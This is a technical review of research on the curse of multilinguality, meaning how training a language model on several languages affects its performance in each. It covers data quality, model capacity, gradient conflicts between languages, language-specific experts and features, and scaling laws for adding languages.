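Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, tested the effect of text quality directly. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters for 200,000 steps on English, French or an even mix of the two. With ordinary web text, the bilingual model averaged 53.5% on six English tests, against 56.3% for the English-only model. In French, the bilingual model scored 49.6% and the French-only model 49.0%. The bilingual model had trained on half as much English as the English-only model, so the English gap alone doesn't show that the network was too small.

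They then used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for their educational value, and a French translation of it. The bilingual model now came within about 1% of the English-only model, despite training on half as much English. When one language had good text and the other had poor text, English scores dropped by about 2% on average.

Training time also mattered. After 30,000 steps, the bilingual model with good text was still 2 to 2.5% behind the English-only model, but by 200,000 steps it had nearly caught up. A network that had run out of capacity would have stayed behind, so the early gap looks like unfinished learning. Conneau and colleagues had also found that an earlier multilingual model stopped training too soon. Longer training and other improvements raised its average accuracy from 71.3% to over 75%. Bafna and colleagues report that the size of the curse in their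 models depended on the amount of data and computing power, and on how they measured it.

The French translation may have helped more than ordinary French text would have, because it contained the same facts as the English pages. The same is true of Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, who translated part of FineWeb-Edu into French, German and Spanish. They trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters, adding one language at a time, and averaged their scores on several tests in each language:

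| Training languages | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.56 | – | – |
| English, French | 54.86 | 39.80 | – |
| English, French, German | 54.39 | 38.59 | 37.09 |
| English, French, German, Spanish | 54.58 | 38.53 | 37.58 |

Wang and colleagues see no significant sign of the curse. English scores held steady even though English fell from 100% to about 22% of the training data. But every model trained on 515 billion tokens, so the English-only model went through its 63 billion tokens about eight times, while the four-language model made fewer than two passes through its text. If the English-only model learned little from the later passes, its extra English training gave it less of an advantage than the difference in shares would imply. French scores dropped by 1.2 points when German was added, which could be a real effect of adding German or chance variation between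 training runs. All four languages also share an alphabet, so the result may not extend to a mix such as English, Chinese and Arabic.

The strongest claim about data quality comes from Datology AI, a company whose business is curating training data. Its paper *ÜberWeb* (Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the curse to "correctable deficiencies in the training data". The researchers paired English with each of 13 other languages and trained models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in each language. Their curation included filtering out poor pages and having a model rewrite some of the good ones.

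Curating only the English text raised scores in the other languages by an average of 3.9%, compared with models trained without this curation. Curating the text in both languages raised those scores by 16.9%. Curating the other language also raised English scores by an average of 1.2%, even though the English text stayed the same. This last result is the most relevant because it shows that poor text in one language can lower a model's scores in another.

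However, every model in these comparisons was trained on exactly two languages, so the experiment can't show whether English would have done better alone or whether adding more languages would hurt. Datology AI's researchers also did larger training runs on all 13 languages with good results, but they compared those models with other developers' models, which differed in much more than their data. The company has a commercial interest in persuading developers that data limits their models more than size does. The evidence in *ÜberWeb* supports a narrower conclusion, that better text makes sharing a model more beneficial.

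### How much of the loss comes from capacity?

In networks below about 100 million parameters with plenty of text in each language, limited capacity probably causes most of the loss. Shaham and colleagues compared each network with a separate model of the same size and found severe harm at 11 and 44 million parameters that disappeared in larger networks. Chang and colleagues found harm in models of up to 46 million parameters while keeping the target language's text, number of passes and tokenizer the same. The 86-million-parameter network of Kesen and colleagues is probably a third case. Rahbar's network was far smaller than these, so it may well have been too small for twelve languages.

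For networks between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, the answer depends on the amount of text and how developers sample it. In the Czech results, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 5 accounts for about two fifths of the total loss at 11 million parameters, half at 44 million, two thirds at 176 million and all of it at 704 million. The remaining loss in the smaller models may come partly from fewer passes over the text as well as from limited capacity. With much more text, as in the experiments of Arivazhagan and colleagues, even a network of 400 million parameters can be too small.

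The experiments at 1 to 3 billion parameters show no clear harm from limited capacity. With clean text and enough training, the differences are usually around a point or less, and some could be chance. Sharing a model may still do harm that help from the other languages cancels out, or that test scores are too coarse to detect. Chang and colleagues trained their largest models on about 65 tokens per parameter, which is within the range of these larger experiments, and adding other languages still hurt as much as removing 63% of the target-language text. They measured that harm as loss on unseen text, and an average over a few tests could easily have missed it.

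Large networks could also run short of capacity if they train on far more text. Foroutan and colleagues trained their main models on about 33 tokens per parameter, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs on about 400. *ÜberWeb* lists a 1.2-billion-parameter model, released in 2026, that was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or over 23,000 per parameter. If the ratio of text to parameters matters as much as Shaham and colleagues found, a model trained that heavily might lose performance from additions that barely affect the others.

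## What do languages share inside one network, and where do they collide?

Because languages share weights, a training step on Spanish text can also help or harm the model's Chinese. Each step uses the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use a simple approximation for the effect on the other language. After a step on text in language *i*, the loss on language *j* changes by about

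$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta\,(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

Here *g* stands for each language's gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. A step that helps one language also helps the other if the dot product is positive, but harms it if the dot product is negative, in which case the gradients conflict. Researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

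### A model with two weights

Take an invented model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, that learns Spanish and Chinese. Both languages have their lowest loss when *a* is 2, but Spanish needs *b* to be 1 and Chinese needs it to be −1:

$$L_{\text{Spanish}} = (a-2)^2 + (b-1)^2 \qquad L_{\text{Chinese}} = (a-2)^2 + (b+1)^2$$

The table gives the effect of one step on Spanish text, with a learning rate of 0.1, from three starting points.

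| Starting weights | Cosine similarity | Spanish loss | Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | 0.6 | 5.00 → 3.20 | 5.00 → 4.00 |
| *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0 | −0.6 | 1.25 → 0.80 | 1.25 → 1.60 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 0 | −1.0 | 1.00 → 0.64 | 1.00 → 1.44 |

At first the model has to learn *a*, which both languages need, so Spanish text improves its Chinese. Once *a* is right, the only remaining error comes from *b*, for which the two languages need different values. An even mix of the two then holds *b* at 0 and leaves each language with a loss of 1, although training on either one alone could bring its loss to 0.

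In this case the conflict comes from a shortage of weights. With a third weight, the model could use *b* for Spanish and the new weight for Chinese. But this works only if the model can identify the input language, which Rahbar's spelling model often couldn't do.

### How often do gradients conflict?

In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for such conflicts in eight-layer language models. They trained some models on a single language and others on English plus one of six languages. The single-language models did better in every language except Swahili. On a test of finding names in text, the single-language models averaged 86.9 and the bilingual ones 84.7. Telugu, with only 300,000 sentences of training text, fell from 82.1 to 76.2, so languages with little training text can lose too.

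The bilingual models spent fewer training steps on each language, which may explain some of the loss. The gradients are more direct evidence of conflict between languages. Every ten steps, Wang and colleagues compared the gradient from a batch of English with the gradient from a batch of Arabic or French. Early in training, the similarity was negative for both pairs, and lower for Arabic than for French. Two batches of English had a positive similarity.

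In the two-weight example, the conflict appears late, when the network can no longer improve in both languages at once. Early conflict may instead arise because the model can't yet distinguish the languages, so training on an English batch may teach it to predict English words everywhere, including in Arabic sentences.

Languages seem to conflict less in larger models. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The cosine similarity between the languages' gradients rarely dropped below −0.1, and it was highest for close relatives such as English and German. It started high and decreased during training, as in the two-weight example. The team also tried PCGrad, which subtracts from each gradient the part that works against another language, but it made little difference because there was little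 conflict to remove.

Two languages can compete for capacity even when the similarity between their gradients is near zero. If Spanish and Chinese mostly change different weights, their gradients won't conflict, but each language still takes up weights that the other could have used. A model can also show no conflict because it is far from its capacity limit. In the first row of the table, the similarity is 0.6, yet both languages will eventually do worse than they would have alone.

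Hoang and colleagues measured gradients during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They translated about 1,600 English examples into seven other languages and trained on all eight versions. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the gradient similarities between languages were often negative. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which was already better at these languages, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Differences in subject matter can't explain the conflicts, because all eight versions had the same content. The conflicts were often concentrated in the network's early or late layers.

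Hoang and colleagues therefore applied PCGrad separately to each block of weights. This raised the average score by 1.6 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-8B, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mix of languages. Scores also rose in five languages absent from the fine-tuning data, so the method may work partly by protecting skills the model already had. But it can't replace missing capacity. In the last row of the two-weight table, subtracting the conflicting parts reduces both gradients to zero, so both losses stay at 1.

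### Which languages collide?

Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained tiny two-layer models on every pair of 83 languages, with a million sentences per language. They compared each language's loss in the bilingual model with its loss in a single-language model, which gave 6,806 scores, two for each pair. Only one showed a benefit, for Bosnian when the model also learned Croatian.

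Adding a partner also took training time from the first language, which probably contributed to the nearly universal harm. Differences between partners are more informative, because every partner took training time. Languages that shared a script interfered less with each other, while sharing a family made no clear difference. The harm could also be one-sided, as with Welsh, which did little damage to its partners but was badly affected itself.

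Results from the small models partly predicted results from larger ones. Alastruey and colleagues trained 24-layer models on Greek alone and on Greek paired with each of four other languages. On a test of recognising what a user is asking for, the Greek-only model scored 45.8%. Models trained with the two languages that had done little harm in the tiny models averaged 42.7%, and models trained with the two that had done a lot averaged 40.2%.

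### Common concepts and separate words

Gradients show how languages affect each other during training, but not what the finished network represents. To study its representations, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as the concept of smallness or the presence of French text. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which applies the technique to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, describes dictionaries of tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which only hundreds are active at once.

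*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) used related methods to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responded when asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in every language and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

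If that pattern is general, a large network has to add less for a new language than a small one does, because it already has more of what the language requires. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and they may differ in more than size. Anthropic also cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports only 540 language-specific features out of two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Most were in the middle to late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The count depends on how strictly one defines "language-specific", and it doesn't measure how much of the network these features take up, because one feature can involve many weights.

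### Disabling the experts for one language

Researchers can observe more directly which weights a language uses in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Chen, Cai and colleagues recorded the router's choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B for *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use, by a set threshold. Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

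The team then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts, in one part of the network at a time, and gave the model maths problems in that language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, followed by a score for how consistently the model answered in the question's language.

| Language | Correct, all experts | Correct, early disabled | Correct, middle disabled | Correct, late disabled | Right language, all experts | Right language, late disabled |
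|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| Japanese | 85.6 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 74.8 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |

Without its late French experts, the model solved as many French problems as before, but its answers almost always switched into other languages. It could still get the problems right because each solution is a number. English, one of the model's two dominant languages, was unaffected. Solving the problem and writing the answer in French therefore depend on partly different weights.

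The separation is much less clean for low-resource languages. Disabling the late experts cut the Swahili score from 54.8% to 20.4%, and disabling the early ones left the model hardly able to understand the questions. Chen and colleagues found that Swahili and Bengali rely more on their own experts than French or German do, and suggest that the model has connected these two languages less well to the knowledge it learned from its main languages. The small effect in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because those layers had fewer exclusive experts to disable.

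These studies agree that the last part of the network is heavily language-specific. This fits with what Arivazhagan and colleagues found, that translating into many languages is harder for a model than translating from them. The evidence on early layers is mixed. Chen and colleagues found many exclusive experts there, but Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov had found more overlap in the lower layers than in the upper ones when they tested which weights could be removed without hurting performance in each language. The models and methods were very different, so both results may be right.

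### Does a model forget languages as it learns?

Competition between languages could also make a model lose something it had already learned. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained a 270-million-parameter version of XLM-R and saved 39 copies during training. They trained a simple classifier for each copy to read grammatical information from the final layer's output, without changing the model.

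The model learned most of this information early. After only 20,000 of its 1.5 million training steps, it was within 2% of its best score in every language on detecting which words in a sentence depend on each other. Later in training, scores on several tasks fell for many languages. The languages that lost most varied by task, and the losses weren't limited to low-resource languages. Blevins and colleagues suggest that limited capacity caused them. Blevins's dissertation, *Multilingual Language Models* (2024), more strongly describes the curse as "causing the model to forget previously learned information".

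Other results from the same experiment make "forget" seem too strong. The model's text predictions kept improving in every language until the end of training. Much of the grammatical information remained in lower layers. The best inner layer beat the final layer by an average of 7.6 points at naming the grammatical relation between two words. The final layer may have become more specialised in choosing the next piece of text. Blevins and colleagues also had no single-language model trained in the same way, so they couldn't show that other languages caused the shift. When Foroutan and colleagues introduced languages in stages, the damage to earlier languages was temporary.

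### How 7,000 languages fit into 30 dimensions

If languages have most of their concepts in common, the network mainly needs a way to keep track of which language it is dealing with. Bafna and colleagues worked out how much room this takes in an ideal set of embeddings. They require two things of it:

- Within each language, similarities between concepts have the same order as in a good reference space. If the reference puts "dog" closer to "cat" than to "bark", the Spanish words must follow the same order.
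- A word is closer to its translation in any language than to any word for a different concept. "Dog" must be closer to "perro" than to "cat" or "gato".

Placing "dog" and "perro" at the same point would satisfy both conditions, but the model could no longer distinguish them. So the proof also requires a minimum distance between any two points.

The construction joins two lists of numbers end to end. One is a vector *z* for the concept, and the other is a vector *u* for the language. If both have length 1 and the joined vector is rescaled to length 1, the similarity between concept *c* in language *l* and concept *d* in language *m* is the average of two cosines:

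$$\cos(x_{c,l},\,x_{d,m}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(z_c, z_d) + \cos(u_l, u_m)\right]$$

If the concepts of dog and cat have a cosine of 0.8, and the vectors for English and Spanish have a cosine of 0.95, then "dog" has a similarity of 0.975 to "perro", 0.90 to "cat" and 0.875 to "gato", which meets the second condition. The first condition always holds, because the language cosine is always 1 within one language, which raises similarities without changing their order.

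The remaining task is to find enough language vectors. If different concepts have cosines of up to 0.9, two different words in one language can have a similarity of up to 0.95. For translations to be closer than that, the cosine between any two language vectors must be above 0.9. Bafna and colleagues also keep it below 0.99, so that the languages stay distinct. These limits mean that any two language vectors must be between about 8 and 26 degrees apart.

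In two dimensions, only four vectors fit, spaced along a narrow arc. In three dimensions, they can spread over a patch of a sphere, which has room for more. With these limits, once there are enough dimensions, each extra one multiplies the number of vectors the proof guarantees by nearly 1.6. Doubling the number of languages therefore takes only about one and a half extra dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of languages. The team also proves that no other arrangement can make it grow more slowly.

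For 7,000 languages, they give every language vector the same value in one dimension and a random direction *y* in 29 others, weighted so that

$$\cos(u_l, u_m) = 0.945 + 0.055\,\cos(y_l, y_m)$$

This stays between 0.9 and 0.99 unless the cosine of the two random directions is above 9/11 or below −9/11. In 29 dimensions, random directions are usually close to perpendicular, and a cosine that extreme has about a 1 in 30 million chance. There are about 24.5 million pairs of languages, so a random arrangement has an average of 0.82 pairs outside the range. Since the average is below one, some arrangements must have none. The version of XLM-R that Blevins and colleagues retrained represents each token with 768 numbers, so adding 30 would increase the total by 4%.

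The theorem covers the geometry of embeddings and leaves out most of what a model has to learn about a language. It assumes that all languages express the same concepts and that the network can place "perro" next to "dog". But the network has to store each such link, and the number of links grows in proportion to the number of languages. At 10,000 words per language, 7,000 languages would need 70 million links. The network also needs room for grammar and for facts that appear in only one language's text.

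The proof also doesn't show that training will find such an arrangement. Bafna and colleagues trained four-layer models on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. In four, the embeddings got worse on all the team's measures as the team added languages. The other four were generally set-ups where the tested languages kept plenty of training text.

### What a new language costs

These findings suggest that the capacity a model needs for another skill depends mainly on how much of that skill is new to it. A model that can already solve a maths problem in English must learn French words and grammar to solve it in French, but it doesn't need to learn arithmetic again. It also needs to recognise when to use French, which may take very little capacity.

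Two results complicate this account. Chang and colleagues found that similar languages did slightly more harm to high-resource languages than dissimilar ones, even though similar languages presumably give the model less new material to learn. And when Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov cut a bilingual model's French training text from 16 million sentences to 100,000, its English scores hardly changed, so the amount of French apparently made little difference to English.

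Even so, a second policy that used the model's existing knowledge for a different purpose would probably take up much less capacity than one that required new skills. It could also take up less capacity than a second language, which brings tens of thousands of new words.

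## How does the penalty change as models grow?

If a large network already has most of what a new language requires, adding that language should harm its performance less than it would harm a small network's. The early experiments fit this prediction. Chang and colleagues found the most harm in their smallest models, and Conneau and colleagues recovered some lost accuracy by widening their network. But those experiments covered only a few sizes, all small, so they can't show how quickly the penalty shrinks as models grow.

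The ATLAS study by Longpre and colleagues covers a much wider range. It measures how much the loss on a given language rises when developers add other languages to training, which we can call the coverage penalty.

### A scaling law that counts languages

Longpre and colleagues devoted 120 of their 774 training runs to this question. The models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. Every language in a mixture got the same share of training. Four of the mixtures had four languages each, including a European one (German, Spanish, French and Portuguese) and an Asian one (Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese). The mixture of 50 included languages with little text, such as Yoruba and Samoan.

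The team combined these results with those of models trained on one or two languages and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A\,K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss on one language, *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens in that language. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. The middle term, or capacity term, is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term, or data term, is the loss from having too little text. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants.

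With a single language, *K*^φ and *K*^ψ both equal 1, and the formula becomes the Chinchilla law, a standard scaling law from 2022. A positive φ means each language needs more parameters as the number of languages grows. A negative ψ means each language needs less text of its own as that number grows, because the model learns some of what it needs from text in the other languages.

The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, and the formula accounted for at least 87% of the variation in loss. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the capacity term by 8% and lowers the data term by 3%. Going from one language to 50 raises the capacity term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%. Longpre and colleagues call this a mild curse, tempered by positive transfer.

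### Adding languages without raising the loss

Suppose a developer wants to multiply the number of languages by *r* without raising the loss on any of them. One way is to enlarge the model and adjust the amount of text until both terms return to their old values. For the capacity term, this requires

$$\frac{A\,(rK)^{\phi}}{N'^{\,\alpha}} = \frac{A\,K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N'}{N} = r^{\phi/\alpha}$$

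where *N*′ is the new number of parameters. The same step for the data term gives the change in text per language. The total amount of text is the text per language times the number of languages, so it picks up another factor of *r*:

$$\frac{D'}{D} = r^{\psi/\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{D'_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{total}}} = r^{1+\psi/\beta}$$

Training compute is proportional to parameters times total tokens, so it grows by

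$$\frac{C'}{C} = r^{1+\phi/\alpha+\psi/\beta} = r^{0.97}$$

The developer could also let one term rise and lower the other to compensate, but that would take more compute. When a model reaches its loss with the least compute, the two terms have a fixed ratio, whatever the number of languages. If the sum of the terms and their ratio both stay the same, each term must too.

Longpre and colleagues work through an example with four times as many languages, and their 2026 summary gives the figures for twice as many. Together, these imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. The last row of the table uses those values for an increase from one language to 50.

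| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times | 1.66 times | 17% less | 1.96 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 32% less | 3.84 times |
| 50 times | 2.6 times | 17 times | 66% less | 44 times |

Sharing a model saves many parameters but almost no compute. Four separate models would take four times as much compute to train as one, compared with 3.84 times for the shared model. They would also hold four times as many parameters as one model, while the shared model holds only 1.4 times as many.

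The same rule gives each language's effective capacity in a shared model of fixed size. With two languages, the capacity term for each is the same as in a single-language model 85% as large, and with 50 languages, 39% as large. An even split of the parameters would leave each of the 50 languages with only 2%, so treating capacity dilution as an even split greatly overstates the loss.

*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality (2026)* attributes the curse to a minimum number of parameters that each language needs for itself. If so, the parameters required should eventually grow in proportion to the number of languages, much faster than the ATLAS law predicts. Between 4 and 50 languages, the two predictions may be hard to tell apart.

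### Why larger models lose less

The law also gives the coverage penalty directly. If each language keeps the same amount of text, going from one language to *K* changes the loss by

$$\Delta L = \frac{A\,(K^{\phi}-1)}{N^{\alpha}} - \frac{B\,(1-K^{\psi})}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first part is the harm from sharing parameters, and the second is the help from other languages' text. Only the harm depends on *N*, and with α at 0.45, it shrinks by nearly two thirds each time the model grows tenfold.

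A hypothetical model with 80 million parameters, trained on one language, has a capacity term of 0.40 and a data term of 0.30. The table shows the effect of adding nine more languages at three model sizes.

| Parameters | Capacity term, one language | Rise in capacity term | Penalty, same text per language | Penalty, same total text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.40 | 0.12 | +0.09 | +0.20 |
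| 800 million | 0.14 | 0.04 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

The capacity term rises by 29% at every size, but the term is smaller in larger models, so the increase is too. At 8 billion parameters, the help from other languages is greater than the harm, and the penalty becomes a slight gain. When the total amount of text stays fixed, each language has only a tenth as much, which adds about 0.11 to the penalty regardless of model size.

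Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models of different sizes with single-language models, training each on 25 billion tokens. The penalty rose with the number of languages and fell with model size. But a model with 50 languages had only half a billion tokens of each, so some of its penalty came from having less text in each language.

More training can also raise or lower the penalty. When the languages divide a set amount of text among them, increasing that amount reduces the penalty, as the team found in models with 2 billion parameters. But when each language has as much text as in the single-language model, more text makes help from other languages less valuable, while the harm from sharing parameters stays the same. Under the law, adding languages can therefore hurt a heavily trained model even if it would have helped earlier in training.

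With the same text per language, the harm outweighs the help when the capacity term is more than about a third of the data term. For models that reach their loss with the least compute, the ratio is also about a third, so the two effects nearly cancel. But that result depends on a small exponent, ψ. If ψ were −0.03 instead of −0.04, with the other exponents unchanged, compute would have to grow by a factor of *r*^1.04, slightly faster than the number of languages.

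### Pairs of languages in larger models

The transfer scores from the same study measure how one language affects another, with zero meaning no effect. In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that didn't. The team measured the scores directly for only some pairs and estimated the rest from fine-tuning runs.

A score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needs about 12% more text in the target language to match the single-language model, and −0.39 means about 20% more. The difference in loss is small because, with β at 0.15, 12 to 20% more text lowers the data term by only 2 to 3%. The scores are therefore closer than they look to the near-zero penalty that the scaling law predicts.

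Longpre and colleagues repeated some of these tests with models of different sizes. In larger models, languages that already helped others, as Spanish helps Portuguese, helped modestly more, and interference, such as that of English with Chinese, weakened, with scores moving closer to zero. This fits Anthropic's finding that the larger of two Claude models shared more features between languages. Scores got worse with longer training, as the scaling law would suggest.

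Which languages a model learns also matters, and the law above ignores that. For a more detailed law, the team counted text in other languages as a fraction of text in the target language:

$$D_{\text{effective}} = D_{\text{target}} + \sum_i \tau_i D_i + \tau_{\text{other}} D_{\text{other}}$$

Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to one in the target language. The sum covers the three languages that most often appear in training alongside the target, and the last term covers the rest. The full version also discounts repeated text.

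The team tested this law on the largest models, which they had left out of the fit. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. *R*² was −0.75 when they counted only target-language text and 0.89 when they also counted other languages. For mixtures left out of the fit, giving each main partner its own value raised *R*² from 0.66 to 0.82, so the loss depends on more than the number of languages.

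In another experiment, models trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages were trained further on just one. At 2 billion parameters, these models were ahead at first, but models trained from scratch on that language overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The other languages may still have been taking up capacity, or a network that has already learned one thing may be slower to learn another. Longpre and colleagues leave the cause open. Their fitted trend implies that a model ten times larger would stay ahead for about 4.5 times as many tokens.

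### Effective parameters in translation models

An earlier study of translation models found a much larger need for extra parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained over 200 models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the vocabulary. Most of the models learned two tasks, such as translating English into German and English into Chinese. The team varied each task's share of training from 5 to 95%. To make capacity the main limit, they used at least 600 million sentence pairs for each task and trained the models until they had almost stopped improving.

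For a task with a share *p* of training, the loss followed

$$L = L_0 + c_p\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Changing the share changed only *c*, and left *L*₀ and α about the same. This let the team ask how large a model trained on one task alone would have to be to reach the same loss. They called the answer the effective number of parameters:

$$\frac{N_{\text{effective}}}{N} = \left(\frac{c_1}{c_p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

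Here *c*₁ is the value of *c* for a model trained only on that task. For example, if α is 0.5 and halving a task's share raises *c* by 41%, the model does as well on that task as a single-task model half its size.

The model's size doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a task gets the same fraction of a small model as of a large one. The coverage penalty still shrinks as the model grows, because the loss above *L*₀ shrinks and sharing raises it by the same percentage at every size (41% in the example). The capacity term in the ATLAS law behaves the same way. A penalty that looks constant when measured in parameters can therefore become very hard to see in the loss.

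For translation out of English, the fraction of the model's size effectively available to a task was close to the task's share of training. A model that spent half its training on German did about as well at German as a German-only model half its size. By contrast, the ATLAS law predicts that a two-language model will match a single-language model 85% as large. The translation models trained on roughly 500 tokens per parameter or more, and they had to write in two languages rather than predict text in each. Either difference might explain the gap, but no experiment has separated their effects.

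Tasks with a small share of training did better than this rule suggests. With 5% of training, German had more than three times the effective parameters that a split in proportion to training share would give it. For translation into English, a task with 5% had more than six times its proportional share. Tasks that translated into English generally helped each other much more, as Arivazhagan and colleagues had also found. Results from two-task models predicted the losses of three-task models fairly well.

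Fernandes and colleagues found no clear difference between pairing German with French and pairing it with Chinese. Kesen and colleagues found something similar in image-reading models, where adding four languages in the Latin alphabet hurt the original four about as much as adding four in new scripts. But Longpre and colleagues found a clear benefit from a shared script, so researchers still disagree about how much similarity reduces the penalty.

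### Does the penalty disappear in a large enough model?

Scaling laws like these predict that the loss from sharing gets smaller, but a direct test needs a large multilingual model and an equally large single-language one. Early evidence lacked the second model. Goyal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling*, built versions of XLM-R with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters, both trained on 100 languages. They compared these with the English-only RoBERTa on five English tests from GLUE:

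| Model | Languages | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 355 million | 92.9 |
| XLM-R | 100 | 550 million | 91.9 |
| Larger XLM-R | 100 | 3.5 billion | 93.0 |
| Largest XLM-R | 100 | 10.7 billion | 93.2 |

The largest multilingual model beat an English-only model about one thirtieth its size. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an English-only model as large as theirs might have done better. The larger XLM-R models trained on about half a trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the 550-million-parameter version, so more training might have improved them. The result shows that a bigger network can make up for the penalty, though the penalty may still exist.

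A more recent study did train matched models, though for images and text. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of two standard designs, ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14, to match images with their captions. English captions made up 44% of their worldwide data. When they added the other languages, they increased the total number of image–caption pairs from 13 billion to 29 billion, so the models still trained on as many English pairs as before. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, and averages for two sets of English tests.

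| Design and training data | ImageNet | 26 tests | 37 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, English only | 79.5 | 69.5 | 66.0 |
| ViT-L/14, worldwide, same amount of English | 78.8 | 67.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-H/14, English only | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| ViT-H/14, worldwide, same total | 79.5 | 71.1 | 67.2 |
| ViT-H/14, worldwide, same amount of English | 81.3 | 74.5 | 69.6 |

Adding languages lowered all three English scores in the smaller model and raised all three in the larger one, but the larger model improved only when the developers kept the amount of English the same. When they kept the total number of pairs fixed instead, the larger model also did worse on English because it had less English data.

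The ATLAS law would predict this pattern, in which the benefit of the added data outweighs the harm once the model is large enough. But training with the extra captions also meant training on 16 billion more image–caption pairs, and images can teach a model to recognise objects whatever language their captions are in. A second language gives a text model no such benefit. The larger batches used for the worldwide data may also have affected the results.

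A small experiment on further training of text models gives similar results. *English is Not All You Need (2026)* tested how accurately Qwen-3 models could solve maths problems and call software tools after training on different numbers of languages. Only the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, got clearly worse with more languages, and only at calling tools. Its accuracy on that task rose up to four or five languages and then fell slightly. The models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.

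### How far the figures reach

The largest model in the ATLAS study has 8 billion parameters, but Goyal and colleagues noted in 2021 that other teams were already building models with hundreds of billions. If the law holds at 800 billion parameters, the harm from sharing would be about an eighth of what it is at 8 billion. No published multilingual experiment tests this prediction directly. *ShapleyLaw (2026)* proposes a newer scaling law for mixtures of languages, but fits it to models with only 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters.

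The ATLAS capacity experiments also gave every language an equal share of training. In a mixture of 50 languages, English would get only 2%, far less than most developers give it. With a larger share, English would probably lose less than the law predicts. Equal shares also require repeating the text of small languages, which the law doesn't account for. Fernandes and colleagues tested shares as small as 5%, so their results may be a better guide to a second policy that takes up a small share of training.

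The mixtures also differed in which languages they contained. Many of the smaller ones contained mostly European languages with plenty of text, while the largest added languages that were less similar and had less text. Some of the law's estimated effect of adding languages may therefore come from which languages were added.

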